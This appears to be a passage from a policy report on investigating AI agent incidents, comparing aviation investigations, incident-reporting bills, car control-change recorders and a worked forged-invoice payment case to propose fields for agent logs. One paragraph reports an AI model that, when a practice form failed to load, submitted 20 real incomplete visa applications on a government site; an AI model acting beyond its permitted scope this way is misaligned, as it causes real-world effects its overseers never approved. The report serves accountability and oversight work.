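US law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aircraft accidents and gives it strong powers to do so. After an accident, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take custody of them. Investigators can enter the site, inspect any related records and facilities, and test the aircraft's parts. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and go to a federal court if somebody refuses. Its investigation takes priority over those of other agencies unless the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, in which case the FBI takes the lead.

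The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a safety rule, and it depends on the companies it investigates. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers, who work under its direction, because few other people understand the equipment. In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Tesla published its own account of the crash data during the investigation, so the NTSB removed the company from it. The NTSB could still require Tesla to supply data, whereas METR could not have required OpenAI to do so after a similar dispute.

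No American agency has a comparable duty for AI incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face showed the need for stronger rules on sharing information. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

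The White House has since demanded more disclosure from AI developers. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic reported this itself. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and asked a senior defence official to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

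Several bills would put reporting into law. A June bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). On 23 July, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers independent evaluation as well as reporting (*Congress moves at tech pace*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

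A duty to report is weaker than a power to investigate, because the developer still chooses what evidence to send. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an investigative safety board to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. In November, a bipartisan bill proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The usefulness of such a board will depend largely on whether it can compel companies to hand over evidence. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the government dismissed in January 2025, had no subpoena power.

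A national board is most useful for investigating serious incidents and near misses that do not lead to a lawsuit, since otherwise nobody outside the company may ever read the log. GovAI recommends independent investigations for those cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A board could not and should not investigate every mistaken email or payment by an agent. Courts can order disclosure in private disputes, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that keeps no adequate log.

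### A person who can answer

Aviation does little to support the last premise, because a safety investigation can succeed without deciding who was at fault. Transaction reports support it more strongly, because a firm has to know who is in charge of each algorithm whose identification code it reports.

A log that names only the company that used the agent does not show who must explain why the agent had permission to act, and change the arrangement if it was a bad one. When several companies run parts of the system, each may blame another. The company's name may be enough for a supplier who only wants its money, if the company has to pay anyway.

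The draft robot standard requires one responsible person for each robot and makes the operating organisation's name optional. That suits a robot in a laboratory. With an AI agent, one person may set the task, another may configure the agent, and a third, at a different company, may be in charge of the model. A log with room for only one name would encourage people to blame that person, so the log needs to list everyone responsible and the role each of them had.

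Sometimes nobody approved the work, as with the agent that handed out assignments in the Hugging Face incident. Law or contract then has to name someone by default, and the obvious choice is whoever decided to run the agents and could have stopped them.

### Who was driving

Some cars already have recorders that show whether a human or a machine was in control. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without further commands from the driver. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). The regulation describes such a system as "in primary control" of the vehicle while it is on.

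An ordinary crash recorder in a car stores speed, braking and similar data for perhaps only 30 seconds (*Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020). The recorder under Regulation 157 instead logs changes of control. It stores the time when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre.

A working party of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, agreed that this recorder is mainly for monitoring safety and showing when the automated system was in control, though people may also use its data to settle liability. Germany gives injured people more help through its Road Traffic Act, which since 2017 has required automated cars to store the time and place of each change of control. The owner must arrange for people with a legal claim from an accident to get the data they need. The data is normally kept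 for six months, or for three years if the car was in an accident. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists similar expectations emerging at the UN, including a defined retention period, a standard format for authorised readers and protection against tampering.

Few cars with systems approved under Regulation 157 have reached the road, so there is little public evidence of how well these recorders help settle disputes. American crashes involving driver-assistance systems give some idea of what to expect, though drivers using those systems remain responsible throughout. In 2022, US road safety officials examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. Someone who checked only who was in control at impact could easily have blamed a driver who had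 no time to react.

Regulation 157 requires the car to record its request for the driver to take over as well as the change of control, so a reader can tell a driver who ignored a warning from one who got none. The system normally has to wait at least ten seconds for a response before it begins stopping the car by itself. An agent's log should likewise show when the agent asked a person for approval, what it displayed and how long the person had to respond.

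A log of whether the person or the system was in control still leaves much unexplained. In the Mountain View crash, Tesla's data showed that Autopilot was on and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds before impact. Investigators needed the driver's phone records to learn that a game had probably distracted him.

### The forged invoice, record by record

In the forged invoice case, the agents had no apparent reason to tamper with the log, but the company did. An investigator could rerun the first subagent if the company had kept the invoice text and the provider still offered the model. Shared numbers would be easy to arrange because one company controls all three agents. The bank also has its own record of the payment, and a court could order the company to produce the log. The hardest part would be identifying the people responsible for the agents.

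The table shows what a log would contain if the company modelled it on each of the older records.

| Model for the log | Finance officer | Main agent | Subagent that read the invoice | Subagent that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | The words of the request | The tasks it assigned and its reasoning trace | The forged invoice, the supplier lookup and perhaps a remark about the new account | The payment order and the bank's reply |
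| Order audit trail | The request's number and time | The numbers of both assignments | The assignment that led to the "payable" mark | Links from the payment back to the invoice and the request |
| Transaction report | A name, if the company treats the request as the decision to pay | A code at most | A code for the decision to pay | A code for sending the payment |
| Custody record | Who has held the stored request | Who has held the main agent's entries | Who has held this subagent's entries | Who has held this subagent's entries |

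A log modeled on the flight recorder would identify the finance officer but not the manager who had let the agent pay new accounts without a second check. The order audit trail would prove that the payment came from the officer's request, but not that the request covered it. The transaction report might end at a subagent's code, with no person named. The custody record starts when somebody collects the log, so it cannot show who might have changed the entries in the previous three weeks.

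A few extra fields would close most of these gaps. The entries below are invented.

| Question the log leaves open | Field to add | Entry for the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Did the request cover a new account? | Limits of the authority, copied into every assignment | Overdue invoices only; new accounts not mentioned |
| Did the account match the supplier list? | Result of a comparison by ordinary code | No match |
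| Who allowed payments to new accounts? | Version of the payment rules and the person who approved it | Version 14, approved by the head of finance on 3 March |
| Who was in charge of each agent? | Name and role beside the agent's code | Payments manager, for all three agents |
| Could a person have stopped the payment? | Time of any approval request, what the person saw and when they replied | No request made |
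| Does the bank's record match the log? | Assignment number in the bank's payment reference | P-0417 in both |
| Could the company have rewritten the log? | Time when an outside auditor received its hash | 6 p.m. on the day of the payment |

With these fields, an investigator could trace the payment to version 14 of the rules and then to the head of finance. The investigator would also rely less on the reasoning trace, because the comparison of account numbers would show that the software had the information needed to stop the payment, whether or not the subagent mentioned it. Better still, the company could set its software to block any payment where the accounts do not match and the officer's authority does not explicitly cover new accounts.

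The head of finance might approve each new version of the rules without reading it. The company could store what the head of finance received before approving version 14, such as a note that this version removed the second check. If the note didn't mention the removal, its writer would bear more responsibility than the head of finance.

The log would still not identify the thief, who is more to blame than anyone at the company. The bank that received the 48,000 euros should know who opened the account, or at least whose identity they used, and the police can use the payment reference to ask for this information.
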